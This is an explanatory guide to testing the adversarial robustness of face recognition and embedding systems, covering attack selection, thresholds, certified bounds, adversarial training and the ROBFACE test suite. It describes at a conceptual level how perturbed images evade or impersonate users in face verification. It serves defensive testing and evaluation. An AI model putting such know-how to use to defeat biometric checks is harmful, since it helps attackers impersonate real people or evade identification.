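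A tester can repeat this comparison with any second embedding network. If images made on the second network change the distance more than images made on the model under test, the direct attack is failing. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) automates part of the diagnosis with six indicators that detect common failures during the search, and gives a fix for each. The indicators helped debug attacks on more than 15 models.

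### Removing the limit

A limit of 255 grey levels lets an attacker turn the probe into any image. Evasion should then succeed on nearly every probe, because the attacker can use a photograph of a stranger, which the system will almost always reject. Impersonation should succeed too, because the attacker can use the target's own enrolled photograph. If the success rate levels off at 70%, nearly all of the other 30% are failures of the search.

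The tester can prove that an adversarial image exists without using gradients, by fading the probe into a stranger's photograph and using bisection to find a blend at which the match fails. This attack is crude and needs a large change, but if DeepFool finds nothing, or returns a larger change than the blend, its search has failed. Dong and colleagues' decision-only attack is a more refined version of this idea.

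A 100% success rate with no limit on perturbation size shows only that the attack can reach the boundary. It may still be poor at finding small perturbations, so the tester also needs to compare it with other attacks.

### Several attacks and the smallest change for each probe

Attacks fail on different images for different reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends running many attacks and scoring the best one for each image, instead of reporting the attack with the best average. In this made-up example, the numbers are the smallest successful changes in grey levels:

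| Probe | Restated DeepFool | PGD with bisection | Decision-only attack | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | none found | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| E | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a limit of one grey level, DeepFool and PGD each succeed on 40% of the probes, and the decision-only attack succeeds on 20%. At least one of the three attacks succeeds on 80% of the probes.

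The choice of attack can matter just as much on real embedding models. Panum and colleagues trained a car-recognition network to resist attacks and then tested it. With the same L2 limit, its Recall@1 was 58.7% under their version of Carlini-Wagner and 37.2% under PGD. A tester who ran only Carlini-Wagner would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by more than 21 percentage points. The researchers warn that their changes to Carlini-Wagner and its settings may have weakened it.

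The attacks should be of different kinds. A sensible set includes a minimal-perturbation attack on the margin, a fixed-budget attack on the distance, a search that uses only the system's decisions, and adversarial images made against another network. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, Zhou and Patel use several white-box attacks on embeddings, each with 32 PGD steps. Some move an embedding as far as possible from its original position, while others raise or lower chosen items in a ranking. Zhou and Patel combine the results into one score, which is convenient for comparing training methods, but an operator can't use it to identify which attack did the most damage.

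Default settings are not enough either. Carlini and colleagues point out that developers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so those attacks may work badly on a new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks tailored to each of thirteen published defences. In most cases, the researchers wrote a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, chose a way to minimise it, and revised both after each attempt. For an embedding system, the distance to the reference is a natural first loss, but attacking a defence that alters the embedding or the lookup may require a different one.

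### Saving the altered image

Saving an image as an 8-bit file usually rounds away changes smaller than half a grey level. The tester should therefore save each successful image in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it and run the complete system on it, including any face detection and alignment.

Suppose evasion succeeds on 90% of probes before the images are saved and 40% after. The network is still vulnerable, but many of the perturbations are so small that rounding removes them when the image is saved. A slightly larger overshoot may fix this, but rounding before counting a success, as Carlini and Wagner do, is more reliable. Both success rates are useful, since the first measures the network's vulnerability and the second measures how often an attacker who can only submit image files would succeed.

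### The threshold and its false accept rate

A system with unit-length embeddings and a Euclidean threshold of 2.0 accepts every pair, so no attack can evade it. A threshold close to zero makes impersonation very hard, but the system also rejects its own users. A report of failed attacks should therefore state the threshold, the distance measure, the false accept rate and the share of genuine pairs that the system rejects before any attack. The threshold must also stay fixed during the attack.

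The false accept rate is also less certain when it is measured on fewer pairs. If a test on 10,000 pairs of different people produces no false accepts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger if the same photographs appear in many pairs.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness must state a threat model (the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes), because otherwise no experiment can contradict it. For example, a tester can refute the claim that no change of up to two grey levels evades the system at a threshold that gives one false accept in 10,000.

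### Upper and lower bounds

Even an attack that passes all these checks may miss a smaller perturbation. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats attacks and proofs as two ways to estimate the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that size, but a failed attack gives no bound. The lower bound comes from a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

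A simple lower bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how far the embedding can move per unit of L2 change to the image. Evasion at a threshold T requires the embedding to move by more than T − d₀, where d₀ is the probe's original distance from its reference. A perturbation δ moves it by at most L‖δ‖, so

‖δ‖ > (T − d₀)/L

With T = 1.0, d₀ = 0.347 and L = 5, evasion needs a perturbation of at least 0.653/5 ≈ 0.131. If the best attack succeeds with a perturbation of 0.4, the smallest successful one lies between 0.131 and 0.4. For a 112 × 112 colour image, these bounds correspond to typical changes of 0.17 and 0.53 grey levels per value.

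For a system that returns the nearest reference, T − d₀ is replaced by the gap between the probe's distance to its own reference and its distance to the nearest wrong one. The bound is half as large for the same gap, because when the embedding moves, one distance can grow and the other can shrink by the full amount of the movement, which narrows the gap by twice that amount. If the probe is 0.347 from its own reference and 1.147 from the nearest wrong one, the gap is 0.8, and a perturbation smaller than 0.8/(2 × 5) = 0.08 can't change the system's answer.

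L is hard to find. Measuring how far embeddings move in tests isn't enough, because an untested change might move them further. Multiplying each layer's largest stretching factor together gives a valid L, but for a deep network the result is usually so large that the bound is useless. With L = 5,000, the guaranteed 0.131 shrinks to 0.00013. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, and that approximating it around a single image often takes minutes.

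### RetrievalGuard

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) avoids this problem by changing the model. It adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the image, then averages their embeddings. The averaged embedding can't change quickly as the image changes, whatever the original network does. If the original embeddings have length one, the Lipschitz constant of the average is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ.

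A slightly sharper version of this bound gives the radius within which a correct nearest-neighbour result stays correct:

r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + gap/8)

The gap is measured on averaged embeddings, as defined above, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A gap of 0.8 gives r ≈ 0.51σ. The same reasoning applies to verification, with (T − d₀)/4 in place of gap/8. The earlier margin, T − d₀ = 0.653, gives r ≈ 0.84σ.

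More noise increases the radius but makes images harder to recognise. Training the network on noisy images improved the results in all of Wu and colleagues' experiments. But the gap can't exceed 2, so the radius can't exceed 1.35σ. At σ = 1, their noisiest setting, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full range of a pixel. Even then, the largest radius that can be certified for a 224 × 224 colour image corresponds to a typical change of about 0.9 grey levels per value.

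The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the method can only estimate the average. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took about three minutes on one graphics card, and set the confidence at 99%. For 128-dimensional embeddings, the method subtracts about 0.07 from the gap to allow for sampling error. About 4% of correctly retrieved images then get no certificate, compared with 14% with 10,000 copies.

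The certificate covers L2 perturbations and nearest-neighbour retrieval. It applies to the averaged model, not the original network, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the averaged model and average the references as well.

### Provably robust Mahalanobis distances

Wang and colleagues use no neural network. They learn a Mahalanobis distance, which weights and combines the input values before comparing two inputs:

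d(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

Training chooses the matrix M. Let x⁺ be a stored example of the correct class and x⁻ one of a wrong class. The smallest L2 change that makes x⁻ at least as close to x as x⁺ is

( d(x, x⁻) − d(x, x⁺) ) / ( 2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖ )

as long as x⁺ is closer to begin with. This is DeepFool's formula, and it is exact here because the boundary between two stored examples is flat in pixel space. The training method, ARML, chooses M to make these distances large.

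Wang and colleagues can compute the exact smallest perturbation for a classifier that uses only the nearest stored example. The table gives the share of MNIST digits that the classifier gets wrong after the worst possible L2 change of each size.

| Distance | No change | 1.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Euclidean | 3.3% | 27.4% | 94.5% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 45.2% | 100% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
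| ARML | 2.4% | 22.2% | 92.4% |

NCA and LMNN are older metric learning methods designed only for accuracy. Both did slightly better than the Euclidean distance on clean digits but much worse under attack, so learning a metric can reduce robustness. ARML improved both accuracy on clean digits and robustness, but even ARML had almost no robustness left at 2.5.

With a vote among the 11 nearest examples, an exact calculation is no longer feasible. For ARML and a change of 1.0, a black-box attack caused errors on 7.7% of digits, while the proof could not rule out errors on 27.6%. The true error rate is between the two, so a tester using only the attack would have reported the lowest possible error rate.

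These proofs cover linear metrics and L2 changes, and Wang and colleagues leave non-linear metrics to future work. One could learn a Mahalanobis distance on top of a network's embeddings, but the formula would then bound the change to the embedding. Converting that bound into one on the change to the image would again require L.

### What adversarial training achieves

Proving that a large embedding network is robust is rarely practical, so most claims of robustness rest on attacks. Panum and colleagues provide a useful benchmark. During training, they used a fast single-step attack from a random start to alter the positive image in each pair or triplet and increase the loss, then trained the network on the result. The table shows Recall@1 for networks trained with contrastive loss. The test attack was PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels.

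| Images | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% | 5.2 times |
| Cars | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% | 25.5 times |
| eBay products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 76.6 times |

This is apparently the source of the "5-76 fold" improvement that Panum and colleagues advertise. The percentages are more informative than the ratios, which depend heavily on how close to zero the ordinary model's accuracy fell under attack. With the triplet loss, accuracy on products rose from 0.2% to 39.3%, almost a 200-fold gain, but the resulting model was less accurate under attack than the contrastive one.

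Even 53.6% may be too high, because the attack took only five steps and a stronger one might succeed more often. Still, the results are plausible for real robustness, because accuracy falls noticeably under attack and differs between datasets. A model that loses no accuracy at 2.6 grey levels would be far more robust than these models, so the tester should first suspect that the attack failed.

Robustness often reduces clean accuracy. In one of Zhou and Patel's experiments on bird images, adversarial training raised their combined robustness score from 3.8 to 35.1 but lowered Recall@1 on clean images from 53.9% to 27.0%. They developed their final method to better balance robustness and clean accuracy.

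### Ensembles for clustering

Ke addresses clustering, where adversarial training has no stored references to use. Ensemble adversarial training splits the training data into parts and trains several networks, each on all parts but one. It makes the adversarial images against the whole ensemble, so each network also learns from attacks that work on the others. The table shows results on birds with the small MobileNetV2 network, under a 10-step PGD attack limited to 8 grey levels. The clustering score, normalised mutual information, is 100 when the clusters match the true classes perfectly.

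| Training | Clustering score: clean | Clustering score: attacked | Recall@1: clean | Recall@1: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0 | 31.0 | 53.3% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial | 59.5 | 35.5 | 53.2% | 18.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 56.9 | 38.0 | 52.8% | 24.0% |

The ensemble did best under attack, but the evidence for its robustness is weaker than the table suggests. The networks vote on the final answer, and Ke chose voting over averaging partly because an attacker can't differentiate a vote. This is a form of gradient masking. An attacker could bypass the vote by summing the networks' gradients, as the training method itself does, but Ke does not say in describing the test whether the attack did this. PGD was also the only attack used. Testing with a decision-only search and with images transferred from other networks would show how much of the advantage remains. However, Ke reports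 that each network in the ensemble was more robust on its own than the other defences, which suggests that the vote doesn't explain the whole advantage.

### Averages and the weakest inputs

Average success rates can hide inputs that are very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They picked training images that a linear estimate like DeepFool's placed closest to a class boundary and replaced each label with the most likely wrong class. After training the defended network on these "canaries", they looked for small changes to the images that made the network predict the correct label.

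When canaries were 1% of the training data, a standard attack limited to 8 grey levels succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images, while the attack on the canaries succeeded on 91.1%. The canaries may be unusually fragile because of their false labels, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary inputs are equally weak. The experiment also did not include embeddings. The gap is still a good reason to report the lowest 1% or 5% of the smallest successful perturbations along with the median. In a face system, those may come from a few users with poor reference photographs.

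### ROBFACE

Running several attacks on every new version of a model is slow. Zhang and Sun's test suite, ROBFACE, replaces these attacks with a fixed collection of altered face pairs. The tester runs the system on them once and counts the correct answers, without needing gradients or access to the network's weights.

To build the suite, Zhang and Sun attacked one ArcFace network using 6,000 pairs of photographs and kept images altered to varying degrees. They then used a genetic algorithm to choose between 1,251 and 3,360 images for each type of change. The algorithm searched for a selection on which the scores of five face systems correlated with their accuracy under PGD.

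Across nine systems, the correlation between ROBFACE scores and PGD results was 0.92 for L-infinity changes and 0.97 for L2 changes. The suite took 14 to 167 seconds per system on average, about 0.3% of the time PGD took. Five of the nine systems were also used to select the images, so only the other four tested whether the suite works on new models. A high correlation also means only that ROBFACE scores and PGD results rise and fall together, so their values can still differ. For changes in lighting, ROBFACE ranked the systems correctly, but its scores differed visibly from the PGD results.

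The larger weakness is that ROBFACE never searches for an adversarial image against the system under test. A model can resist all the transferred images and still fail under a direct attack, so a good score adds little evidence of robustness. But masked gradients can't affect a test that uses no gradients, so a poor score after a failed DeepFool run is strong evidence that the run failed because of a problem with the attack, not because the model is robust.

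Developers can also train on the suite. Zhang and Sun fine-tuned one system on the public images, and its score for simulated glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. On a new selection made with a different random seed, it scored 0.52, so about half of the improvement carried over to new images and the rest came from memorising the public ones. A team that uses ROBFACE to screen new versions should therefore keep its own selection secret and run direct attacks before each release.
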